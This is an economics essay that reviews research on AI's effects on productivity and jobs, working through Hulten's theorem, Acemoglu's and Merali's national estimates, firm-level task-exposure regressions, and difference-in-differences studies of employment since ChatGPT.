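Merali's next project, ECONbench, will have to deal with this problem. The LessWrong post describes it as a standing panel of consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts who do standardised tasks whenever a developer releases a major model. With worker intercepts, the panel would give much more precise estimates than recruiting new people each time. But if everyone switches to the new model at once, the intercepts can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of practice. Randomly keeping some panel members on an older model in each round would solve this, although it would leave fewer people to test the new one.

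## From time saved on tasks to national productivity

Merali uses the nine-task experiment to project that AI could raise US productivity by about 20 percent over a decade. The formula comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), which put the gain at no more than 0.66 percent. Both calculations multiply the same few inputs, so we can trace the thirtyfold gap to particular assumptions.

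### Hulten's theorem

The formula is a version of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It concerns total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If tasks become cheaper to perform, then

$$\Delta\ln\text{TFP}\approx\sum_i s_i\,c_i$$

where $s_i$ is task $i$'s share of GDP and $c_i$ is the proportional fall in its cost. If memos account for 2 percent of GDP and AI makes them 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2 percent. The country can have the same memos as before and use the resources it saved to make something else.

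The theorem assumes that prices reflect costs and that the freed resources are put to equally valuable uses. It is also an approximation for small changes. When a task becomes much cheaper, its share of spending changes, so the original share is no longer the right weight.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu needs four numbers:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | The 2023 exposure ratings, weighted by each occupation's wage bill |
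| Share of those that AI can do profitably within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | The average from two studies, of call-centre work and professional writing |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | Industry data |

The product is 0.66 percent over ten years. With the labour share of 57 percent that Merali uses, it is 0.70 percent.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the two studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. He assumes that at most 73 percent of exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves a quarter as much on the rest. These assumptions, which he calls speculative, multiply the gain by $0.73+0.27\times0.25\approx0.80$ and lower it to 0.53 percent.

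GDP can grow more than TFP if firms also invest more. Acemoglu's first estimate implies a GDP gain of 0.93 to 1.16 percent if the capital stock grows in line with TFP, and up to about 1.56 percent if investment responds as it did to earlier automation. But the extra investment requires consumers to consume less, so it doesn't make them better off in the way that higher TFP does.

### How Merali reaches 20 percent

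Merali keeps the exposed share and the labour share but drops the 23 percent, on the grounds that running a language model costs very little compared with a professional's wage. Merali also replaces the 27 percent with a much larger number. It starts from the reported 81 percent gain in base earnings per minute, then assumes that better models cut task times by 8 percent a year. Five years on, at the middle of the decade, the gain is

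$$\frac{1.813}{0.92^5}-1=1.751$$

or 175 percent, and the national figure is

$$0.199\times1.751\times0.57\approx0.199$$

Dropping the profitability factor multiplies the 0.70 percent result by 4.3. The higher starting gain multiplies it by another 3.0, and five years of progress by another 2.2.

Merali had already done a similar calculation with the translation experiment and got 6.9 percent. That calculation assumed a gain of 61 percent per task, based on the gains from the two studies Acemoglu used, scaled up for the models expected in 2030. The national projection nearly tripled in a year because the assumed gain per task nearly tripled.

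The first correction changes the baseline for the 81 percent gain from the omitted cell to the control group's average, which reduces the gain to 57 percent. Five years of progress then raise it to 138 percent. With this correction, the national figure falls to 15.7 percent.

### A productivity gain is not a cost saving

The larger problem is that the theorem takes a cost saving, and the 175 percent is a gain in output per minute. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per minute needs 36 percent of the time for the same output, so the saving is 64 percent. Using that instead gives

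$$0.199\times0.64\times0.57\approx0.072$$

or about 7 percent.

Acemoglu uses "productivity improvement" at the task level to mean cost savings, which may be where the confusion began. The two are close when the numbers are small, since a productivity gain of 27 percent is a cost saving of 21 percent. But no cost can fall by more than 100 percent. Labour in the exposed tasks makes up $0.199\times0.57=11.3$ percent of costs, so even if AI did all of that work for free, the formula would give 11.3 percent, which is less than Merali's 20 percent.

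With savings this large, the approximation itself is also poor. The task model allows a better calculation if we treat the labour in exposed tasks as a single input with cost share $s$. If its productivity rises by a proportion $b$, output rises by

$$\left[1-s+s\,(1+b)^{\lambda-1}\right]^{\frac{1}{\lambda-1}}-1$$

where $\lambda$ is the elasticity of substitution between this input and everything else.

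| $\lambda$ | Gain in output when $b$ is 175% |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.7% |
| 1 | 12.2% |
| 2 | 19.9% |

Merali's multiplication is exactly right if $\lambda$ is 2, meaning that as memos and slide decks get cheaper, the economy uses far more of them in place of other things. With $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, as in Acemoglu's task model, Merali's other inputs imply a gain of about 8 to 12 percent.

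The next table uses the simple formula again and varies the other inputs. The third row leaves out the 8 percent annual trend, because much of it could reflect the benefit of having any AI at all.

| Result taken from the experiment | Using the productivity gain | Using the cost saving | Cost saving, with 23% of exposed tasks profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% gain, then 8% a year | 19.9% | 7.2% | 1.7% |
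| 57% gain, then 8% a year | 15.7% | 6.6% | 1.5% |
| 57% gain, no further progress | 6.5% | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| 9% less time, no further progress | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The last row uses the fall in average task time instead of the rise in average earnings per minute, because task time is the relevant measure for an employer with a fixed set of tasks. The confidence interval for that fall is consistent with anything from a small national loss to a gain of 2.6 percent. The row's estimate also leaves out any improvement in the quality of work. Still, the same experiment can support a figure of 1 percent or 20 percent, depending on how one averages across workers and what one assumes about progress.

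Once we use cost savings, the result depends heavily on the profitability factor and hardly at all on the choice between 81 and 57 percent. Merali has a good reason to reject the 23 percent figure, which comes from a different technology. But dropping the factor altogether means assuming that AI does or assists every exposed task, everywhere, by the middle of the decade. Cheap inference doesn't guarantee that, because firms also have to connect AI to their systems, check its work and persuade people to use it.

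One of Merali's choices lowers the estimate instead. Merali uses the middle of the decade, while Acemoglu's figure is the gain after ten years. Extending the 8 percent trend to year ten would raise the cost saving to 76 percent and the national gain from 7.2 to 8.6 percent.

### What comparisons within cells leave out

Hulten's theorem weights each task by its share of spending. Merali's pooled estimate instead reflects the mix of tasks in the experiment. AI raised earnings much less on the agentic tasks, so a different mix would have given a different national projection. Nobody knows which mix matches the fifth of the US economy that is exposed to AI.

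The experiment also fixes prices, so a task pays $15 no matter how many other people become able to do it faster. In a market, competition would push down the price of a memo. This would help buyers, but analysts' earnings per minute would rise by less than their output.

Time saved on a task raises national output only if the worker or employer finds something useful to do with it. Study data don't capture this, because a participant who finishes ten minutes early leaves the study. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that traditional companies often change little about how they organise work even when individual employees become more productive. Early adoption can also reduce productivity. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI to Boost U.S. Productivity by 0.9% Annually Over Next Decade* (2026), Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto found that firms using AI heavily had a short-term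 productivity loss of about 1.3 percent before they improved.

An experiment on existing tasks can't measure the value of new ones, which could be large. Acemoglu points out that their value could also be negative, as with deepfakes or the arms race between hackers and security software. In a deliberately speculative calculation based on a study of social media, he estimates that AI could appear to raise GDP by 2 percent while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of their consumption.

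Finally, most work differs from the tasks researchers test. More than 70 percent of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. Productivity gains were around 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials but 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, and generally even lower in studies of ordinary workplaces where researchers didn't control who got AI. These differences are a reason to doubt that a gain of 57 percent, let alone 175, would hold across the economy.

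### The case that Acemoglu's figure is too low

The best objection to Acemoglu's estimate is that it treats AI as if it had stopped improving. The 27 percent comes from studies of models that are now several generations old, and the exposed share comes from ratings of what AI could do in early 2023. Acemoglu also leaves out new tasks and any effect on scientific research, because large advances there seemed unlikely within ten years. That choice was defensible in 2024 but is much harder to defend now. Even Moll and Imas (2026), who argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that the answer is probably no, say that the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening.

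Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on national productivity has barely changed. In June 2026, Lichtenberg reported it as roughly 0.55 percent over the next decade (*Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, 2026).

Other economists get much larger numbers from similar formulas. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who also published in 2024, and with those in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). That working paper, from Anthropic's research institute, sets out three scenarios for the years to 2030.

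| | Exposed tasks | Share of those where AI is used | Cost saving | Labour share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in six years |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

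Korinek and colleagues measure the saving as a fall in the logarithm of cost. I have converted these falls to percentages, which are smaller, so their gains are larger than the product of the numbers shown here.

The assumed saving per task differs by a factor of about two between the lowest and highest rows, but the share of all tasks where AI is used ranges from 4 to 30 percent. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how widely AI will be used, which an experiment that gives people a chatbot can't settle.

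GDP rises by more than TFP in these scenarios. By 2030, GDP is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent larger than it would be without AI, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15 percent a year by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenarios illustrate what different assumptions imply, and their paper doesn't present any of them as a forecast.

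Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade, even if models did not improve. The estimate relied on Claude's own judgements of how much time it saved in users' conversations, and left out time people spent on the task outside the chat. The Decoder reported that Anthropic later cut the estimate by about half to allow for tasks at which Claude fails.

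Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, give a middle estimate. Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief start from Acemoglu's method and expect AI to add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth, according to the abstract reproduced by the economics blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*. That comes to roughly 3 to 9 percent over ten years, a range that includes the corrected version of Merali's projection.

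Moll and Imas consider GDP growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely. One reason to expect limited growth is that tasks are complements, so the ones AI can't do hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, call these tasks "weak links" and argue that they restrain explosive growth.

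Economists can't yet use national data to choose between these estimates. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity still appears small, and that the recent pickup in US productivity probably has older causes. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026. In a survey of 6,000 executives by Nick Bloom and coauthors, summarised by Princeton (2026), respondents reported little effect from AI over the previous three years but expected it to double productivity growth over the next three.

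## Comparing tasks within the same firm and occupation

National data can't yet show how AI affects work, but company records can show which skills firms stop asking for after they adopt it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) uses résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023 to study publicly traded US companies. Because these firms weren't randomly assigned to use AI, the researchers rely on fixed effects much finer than the cells of an experiment and, for employment, on an instrumental variable.

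### Exposure that differs between firms

To avoid giving each task a fixed rating, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) measures exposure separately for each job posting, while Hampole and colleagues identify what each firm uses AI for.

The data come from the résumés of employees who build AI for their employers and describe this work to attract recruiters. A keyword search found about 560,000 positions involving such work, and a language model extracted about 1.06 million AI applications from their descriptions. One JPMorgan Chase employee, for example, worked on models that forecast risk and fraud in car, credit card and home lending.

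The researchers then turned each application and each O*NET task into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured how similar they were. The task closest to the JPMorgan application was a credit analyst's: preparing reports on the risk of lending money. An application counts as relevant to a task if their similarity is in the top 5 percent of all pairs. The exposure of task $j$ at firm $f$ in year $t$ is

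$$E_{jft}=\xi_{jft}\times\ln(1+N_{ft})$$

where $N_{ft}$ is the firm's number of AI applications and $\xi_{jft}$ is the share of them relevant to the task. Suppose a bank has 200 applications and 30 of them are relevant to checking transactions for fraud. The task's exposure is $0.15\times5.3=0.80$. At a retailer with 200 applications, of which only four are relevant, it is 0.11.

This method misses AI that firms buy from outside. Even so, when the researchers grouped firms by industry and size, the share of firms with at least one AI builder correlated at 0.9 with the AI use firms reported in a Census Bureau survey. A bigger limitation is that similar wording can't show whether AI replaces people in a task or helps them with it. To find out, the researchers looked at what firms asked for in later job postings.

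### The strictest regression

The average posting lists 17 skills. For each task, Hampole and colleagues calculated what share of the skills in a firm's postings for an occupation related to that task. They then compared the share over five years, $B$, with the share over the next five, $A$. They measured the change with a formula that Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, also apply to the number of job postings:

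$$\Delta S=200\times\frac{A-B}{A+B}$$

For small changes this is almost the same as a percentage change, but it also works if one of the shares is zero. The strictest regression is

$$\Delta S_{joft}=\beta E_{jft}+\alpha_{oft}+\gamma_{jt}+\varepsilon_{joft}$$

where $o$ is the occupation. The firm-by-occupation-by-year intercept $\alpha_{oft}$ absorbs anything that affects all of an occupation's tasks equally at one firm in one year, such as a hiring freeze. The task-by-year intercept $\gamma_{jt}$ absorbs anything that changes demand for a task equally at every firm, such as a new reporting rule. O*NET mostly writes separate tasks for each occupation, so the task-by-year intercepts are close to profession-by-task fixed effects with a new set for each year.

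To see what comparison is left, take analysts at two hypothetical banks. Only the first bank has built AI for fraud checks.

| Change in share of skills listed | Fraud checks | Client communication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with AI for fraud checks | −12% | +2% | −14 points |
| Bank without it | −5% | +1% | −6 points |

At the first bank, demand for fraud skills fell by 14 points relative to client skills. It fell by 6 points at the bank without AI, so the regression estimate of AI's effect is the remaining 8 points.

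The task-by-year intercepts would also absorb any effect of AI that is the same at every firm, so the estimate comes entirely from differences in what firms built. If every bank bought the same fraud software and demand for fraud checks fell equally at all of them, the regression would show no effect.

Neither set of intercepts removes a change that affects one task at one firm. If a bank outsources its fraud checks in the same years that it builds AI for them, the regression would attribute the whole fall in that task to AI. Hampole and colleagues don't use an instrument for this regression, so they can't rule out such cases.

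They find that one standard deviation more exposure reduces the relative demand for a task's skills by 1.9 percent over five years, with a standard error of 0.1. A 10 percent share for fraud skills in the bank's postings would fall to about 9.8 percent. Regressions with less detailed firm and occupation effects give reductions of 2.0 to 2.1 percent.

The size of the effect is less certain than the standard error suggests. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Hampole and colleagues put the reduction at 4.5 percent. They also calculate standard errors as if different occupations at the same firm were unrelated, although a single AI project can affect several of them. Employers may also stop listing a skill because they take it for granted. Still, the direction of the result suggests that this kind of AI mostly replaced labour in the tasks it resembled.

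### What the intercepts remove

This result doesn't show whether the bank now employs more or fewer analysts. Suppose it had 100 analysts who spent 20 percent of their time on fraud checks, equivalent to 20 full-time people, and that AI reduces this share to 15 percent. Fraud checks now take the equivalent of 9 full-time people if the bank employs 60 analysts, or 21 if it employs 140. The share falls equally in both cases, so the regression result is the same.

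Replacing the shares with a count of analysts wouldn't let the regression measure effects on employment as long as it kept $\alpha_{oft}$, which absorbs anything that happens to the whole occupation at that firm. To study employment, the researchers have to drop some of the intercepts and compare occupations or firms.

| Comparison | Main fixed effects | What they remove |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in one occupation at one firm | Firm-by-occupation-by-year, task-by-year | Total demand for the occupation |
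| Occupations at one firm | Firm-by-year, sometimes occupation-by-year | Growth of the firm |
| Firms in one industry | Industry-by-year | Growth of the industry and the economy |

### Mean exposure and concentration

To connect tasks to employment, Hampole and colleagues use a model in which each task combines a person's time with software. AI reduces the logarithm of the software's cost by $\varepsilon_j$ in task $j$. Two numbers then summarise the direct effect on an occupation:

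$$m=\sum_j\omega_j\varepsilon_j,\qquad C=\sum_j\omega_j(\varepsilon_j-m)^2$$

The weights $\omega_j$ measure each task's importance and add up to 1. Mean exposure, $m$, is the average improvement across tasks. Concentration, $C$, is the variance of the improvements, which is high when AI greatly improves a few tasks and leaves the rest alone. The change in employment $N_{of}$ in occupation $o$ at firm $f$ is approximately

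$$\Delta\ln N_{of}\approx\zeta\eta_m\,m+\frac{\zeta\eta_o^2}{2\kappa}\,C+\text{firm growth}+\text{economy-wide change}$$

Here $\zeta$ is how strongly workers respond to pay when they choose a job, and $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, is how hard it is to move time from one task to another. The other two terms are

$$\eta_m=-\frac{s(\nu-\chi)}{\zeta+\nu s+\chi(1-s)},\qquad \eta_o=-\frac{s\kappa(\nu-\psi)}{1-\kappa+\kappa\,(\nu s+\psi(1-s))}$$

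where $s$ is software's share of a task's cost. The three elasticities of substitution are $\nu$ between software and labour in a task, $\psi$ between the tasks of an occupation, and $\chi$ between occupations at a firm.

Higher mean exposure reduces employment if $\nu$ exceeds $\chi$, because the displacement effect is then larger than the productivity effect. Concentration can only raise employment, because $\eta_o$ is squared.

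Hampole and colleagues contrast a customer service chatbot, which affects most of an agent's tasks, with a tool that files expense reports. Suppose both jobs have five equally important tasks. The direct effect is about $-0.143\,m+0.207\,C$, using the values the researchers chose for a diagram ($\nu=3$, $\chi=2$, $\psi=0.5$, $\zeta=1$, $\kappa=0.5$) and an assumed $s$ of 0.5.

| | Chatbot | Expense-report tool |
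|---|---|---|
| Fall in log software cost | 0.2 in all five tasks | 1 in one task, 0 in the others |
| Mean exposure | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Concentration | 0 | 0.16 |
| Effect of the mean | −2.9% | −2.9% |
| Effect of concentration | 0 | +3.3% |
| Change in employment | −2.9% | +0.4% |

The two technologies have the same mean exposure but opposite effects on employment. Someone who no longer files expense reports can spend the time on other work, while the customer service agent has no unaffected task to turn to. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) give automatic telephone switching, which displaced operators, as a historical example of the customer service case.

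Concentration doesn't guarantee that employment will rise. Its effect grows with the square of the improvement, so it matters less when the improvement is small. If the expense-report tool reduced the log cost by 0.5 instead of 1, employment would fall by 0.6 percent.

To apply the model to real firms, the researchers calculate the mean and variance of $\xi_{jft}$ across an occupation's tasks and multiply each by $\ln(1+N_{ft})$. For example, sales managers and telemarketers have similar mean exposure to AI for customer service, but the sales managers' exposure is more concentrated, so the model predicts smaller job losses for sales managers.

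### The university hiring instrument

Firms choose how much AI to adopt and where to use it. Large, established firms adopt more but tend to grow slowly, which could hide a benefit of AI. Firms might also choose to use AI in occupations where they struggle to hire. An instrument helps if it affects AI adoption but has no other connection to employment growth, because researchers can then use only the part of adoption that the instrument predicts.

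Hampole and colleagues base theirs on where firms used to recruit. They predict the share of a firm's workers who build AI as

$$\hat p_{ft}=\sum_u w_{uf}^{2005\text{–}09}\times a_{u,-f,t}$$

where $w_{uf}$ is the share of the firm's 2005–2009 workforce that came from university $u$, and $a_{u,-f,t}$ is the share of that university's graduates at other firms who now build AI. Suppose 2 percent of one university's graduates build AI and 0.5 percent of another's do. A firm that drew 60 percent of its workers from the first and 40 percent from the second has a predicted share of 1.4 percent. With the proportions reversed, it would be 1.1 percent.

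State Street and BNY Mellon are similar financial companies, but State Street recruited mostly from universities in New England, while BNY Mellon recruited more from Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. This difference matters for AI adoption if AI talent is scarce. In a 2018 survey of firms testing AI, the firms that said a lack of talent had held them back employed 36 percent of the workers.

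The researchers predict how many applications a firm has by multiplying $\hat p_{ft}$ by its current workforce. They predict which occupations these applications affect from each occupation's average exposure at all other firms. The instrument therefore excludes variation in where each firm chooses to direct its AI, which the task-level estimate relies on. With intercepts for each firm-year and occupation-year, they test whether generally exposed occupations shrink more at firms with high predicted adoption.

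The method needs three assumptions:

- No single firm influences how many of a university's graduates go into AI.
- A firm's old recruiting pattern is related to its later growth only through AI adoption.
- Recruiting patterns last long enough to predict later hiring.

The data support the third assumption. A university's share of a firm's workforce in 2005–2009 strongly predicts its share in 2014–2018, and the predicted share of AI workers predicts the actual share.

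The second assumption is the easiest to doubt. Firms that recruit from prestigious universities, which produce many AI specialists, may grow faster anyway, be in booming technology regions, or get better engineers of every kind. To check, the researchers excluded the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, the 50 firms that employed the most, and technology industries. Separately, they controlled for the predicted supply of computing and engineering graduates. Exposure still reduced employment and concentration still raised it.

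Firm-by-year intercepts help too, because they absorb the faster growth of a well-run or well-located firm. But they can't absorb a difference that affects only exposed occupations. For example, large firms may already have been moving exposed jobs abroad faster than small ones. Because the predicted number of applications depends on firm size, the estimated effect of AI could then include those losses. Controlling for firm size multiplied by exposure would address this.

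### Effects on employment

This table shows how a one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure or in concentration affects employment in an occupation at a firm over five years. The figures are changes in log employment, multiplied by 100, with standard errors in brackets. The regressions leave out computing and mathematical occupations because many of those workers build or maintain the AI.

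| | Firm-by-year effects | Firm-by-year and occupation-by-year effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure, no instrument | −8.0 (0.6) | −5.7 (0.6) |
| Concentration, no instrument | +1.9 (0.4) | +1.3 (0.3) |
| Mean exposure, with instrument | −14.6 (0.9) | −10.4 (1.0) |
| Concentration, with instrument | +7.5 (0.9) | +7.5 (1.4) |

In the researchers' preferred version, higher mean exposure reduces an occupation's employment within the firm by about 14.5 percent, and higher concentration raises it by about 7.5 percent. The reduction shrinks to 10.4 percent when occupation-by-year intercepts remove each occupation's general trend.

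The instrument roughly doubles the estimated effect of mean exposure and quadruples that of concentration. Hampole and colleagues attribute this to measurement error, since résumés give only a rough picture of a firm's AI and random errors push estimates towards zero. As a result, the share of the loss from an extra standard deviation of mean exposure that is offset by an extra standard deviation of concentration rises from about a quarter without the instrument to half or more with it.

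Occupations with higher mean exposure also tend to have more concentrated exposure, with a correlation of about 0.67. An occupation with mean exposure one standard deviation higher therefore typically has concentration about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher. Using the preferred estimates, the combined effect of these two differences is $-14.6+0.67\times7.5$, or about −10 percent.

### Why the net effect is small

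With the instrument, one standard deviation more AI adoption also raises a firm's employment growth over five years by 6.8 percentage points. Hampole and colleagues combine this firm effect with the two exposure effects to estimate the percentage change in each occupation's employment due to AI, relative to the average.

| Occupation group | Mean exposure | Concentration | Employers' AI use | Total |
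|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and financial | −9.8 | +5.9 | +1.7 | −2.2 |
| Architecture and engineering | −6.6 | +2.5 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Legal | +10.9 | −6.3 | +2.9 | +7.6 |
| Food preparation and serving | +13.3 | −6.4 | −11.4 | −4.6 |

Food workers have a positive figure in the first column because their tasks are less exposed than average. Their overall figure is still negative because most of their employers don't adopt AI, and those employers grow more slowly.

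Within firms, employment in highly paid, exposed occupations falls by about 3.1 percent relative to the lowest-paid occupations. Once the growth of AI-adopting firms is included, employment rises slightly in the highest-paid occupations and barely changes in the middle 60 percent of the pay distribution.

"Small" here refers to how much AI shifted employment between occupations. The totals must average zero across the workforce because the year intercepts absorb any change in overall employment. The abstract's statement that "overall employment effects are modest" therefore claims more than the regressions can show. AI could have created or destroyed many jobs across the economy without changing these figures. Adopting firms may also have grown by taking customers from their rivals.

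The firm effect is the least reliable part of the calculation because estimating it requires dropping the firm-by-year intercepts. In the regression with industry-by-year intercepts, the coefficient on AI adoption falls from 19.7 to 7.6 when the researchers exclude the leading AI universities, AI employers and technology industries. The exposure coefficients change much less.

### AI from before ChatGPT

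The regressions relate exposure scores to changes over the following five years, and the data end in 2023, so the scores date from 2018 or earlier. These firms mostly used AI to forecast sales, detect fraud and analyse business data. A general-purpose chatbot may affect more of an occupation's tasks at once, in which case concentration would offset less of the loss. The small net effect therefore can't be used to predict employment after 2022. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that young workers in exposed occupations began to fall behind in that period.

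A comparison within firms can hide large differences between them. *Labor, Despite AI* (2026), by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, uses slightly newer data and links the same kind of exposure measure to the tax records of workers at firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022. In a model with an intercept for each worker and each firm-year, wages grew 2 to 3 percent more after adoption for workers in the most exposed tenth of occupations than for their colleagues. But at firms that reduced their workforce, the estimated effect on exposed workers' wage growth was about −6 to −7 percentage points two years after adoption.

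## Occupation-level exposure and employment since ChatGPT

The company records behind those results end just as chatbots were spreading. Newer data on jobs and pay cover the years since but rarely show what AI a firm uses. Most researchers therefore give each occupation one fixed exposure score and ask whether high-scoring occupations have done worse since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

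Because occupation intercepts absorb a fixed score, the regression can only estimate how the score's effect changes over time. The standard version, called difference-in-differences, is

$$y_{ot}=\alpha_o+\delta_t+\beta\,(E_o\times\text{Post}_t)+\varepsilon_{ot}$$

Here $y_{ot}$ is an outcome such as log employment in occupation $o$ in month $t$, $E_o$ is the exposure score, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after ChatGPT's release. Each occupation has its own intercept $\alpha_o$, and each month has its own intercept $\delta_t$. If there are only two groups, $\beta$ is the change in the exposed group minus the change in the other group. As with the company records, $\beta$ can't measure the total number of jobs lost or created.

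For $\beta$ to measure the effect of AI, the two groups must satisfy the parallel-trends assumption:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta y^0\mid\text{exposed}]=\mathbb{E}[\Delta y^0\mid\text{less exposed}]$$

where $\Delta y^0$ is the change that would have happened without generative AI. Nobody can observe this for exposed occupations after 2022, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. They usually run an event study, which estimates a separate $\beta$ for every month.

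### When an old trend looks like an effect of AI

Suppose employment in less exposed occupations stays at 100, while employment in exposed occupations has been shrinking since 2020. In the first row below, AI has no effect. In the second, AI eliminates 2 extra jobs in 2023, 4 in 2024 and 6 in 2025.

| Employment in exposed occupations | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
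| Old trend only | 104 | 102 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 94 |
| Old trend and AI | 104 | 102 | 100 | 96 | 92 | 88 |

In the first row, average employment falls from 102 before ChatGPT to 96 after it. The regression therefore estimates that AI caused the loss of 6 jobs, although it caused no job losses.

Giving the exposed occupations their own linear trend corrects the estimate in the first row but not the second. In the second row, AI reduced employment by an average of 4 jobs over the three years. The regression estimates a loss of 10 jobs without the trend. Adding the trend lowers the estimated loss to 1, because the fitted line also absorbs most of the AI effect, which grows over time. Extending a trend fitted only to 2020–2022 would give the right answer here, but only because that trend did continue.

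### Exposed jobs before ChatGPT

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Morgan Frank and colleagues measured the risk of claiming unemployment insurance by dividing the number of claimants in each US state and major occupation group by employment, using monthly claims from January 2015 to October 2025. This risk is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. The gap widened during the pandemic, then began to narrow sharply in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. In some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared. In the most exposed occupations, the risk stopped rising soon after the release, when an effect of AI should have been growing.

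A regression with only the post-ChatGPT term shows a large and highly significant increase in risk for exposed occupations. When Frank and colleagues added the product of exposure and the Federal Reserve's interest rate, the post-ChatGPT terms were no longer significant and added less than 0.001 to R-squared.

This shows that the post-ChatGPT estimate is fragile, but not that interest rates caused the deterioration. The rate was below about 2.5 percent from 2015 to mid-2022 and around 4 percent or higher in all the post-ChatGPT data, so the period of high rates nearly coincides with the period after ChatGPT's release. The interest-rate term fits better because rates started rising earlier, but anything else that hurt office work in early 2022 would also fit well.

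Unemployment claims also miss most new graduates, who often can't claim, so the researchers examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Compared with earlier classes at the same stage, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were under-represented among people starting the most exposed tenth of jobs, even before ChatGPT. They were not under-represented in the least exposed tenth. But recent graduates were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a broader problem than AI.

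### The decline among young workers

The strongest evidence of harm comes from the payroll company ADP. In the August 2026 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations has fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022. In the other three-fifths it has grown by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed group is therefore

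$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx19\text{ percent}$$

below where it would be if it had kept pace. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent across the sample.

Firms hired fewer young people in these occupations, but layoffs and departures did not increase. Base pay hardly changed, although the data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

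The researchers also regressed each occupation's percentage change in employment on its exposure group. Using the change removes the occupation's intercept, so the regression is a difference-in-differences with two dates. The table compares the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth for ages 22 to 25, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Characteristics controlled for | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
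|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Working from home | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Education is the only control that changes the estimates much, and its effect is hard to interpret. If the pandemic damaged young graduates' skills, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason unrelated to AI, the smaller estimates that control for education are better. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. But the gap also appears among occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, so a problem specific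 to graduates can't be the whole explanation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that young workers' employment in the most and least exposed occupations was not moving in parallel before ChatGPT. Employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall could simply be the end of a pandemic boom, and most of that drop had happened by November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level, which a return to normal should not have done. This is a good reply to the claim that the whole decline was a correction, though it doesn't show that AI caused the rest.

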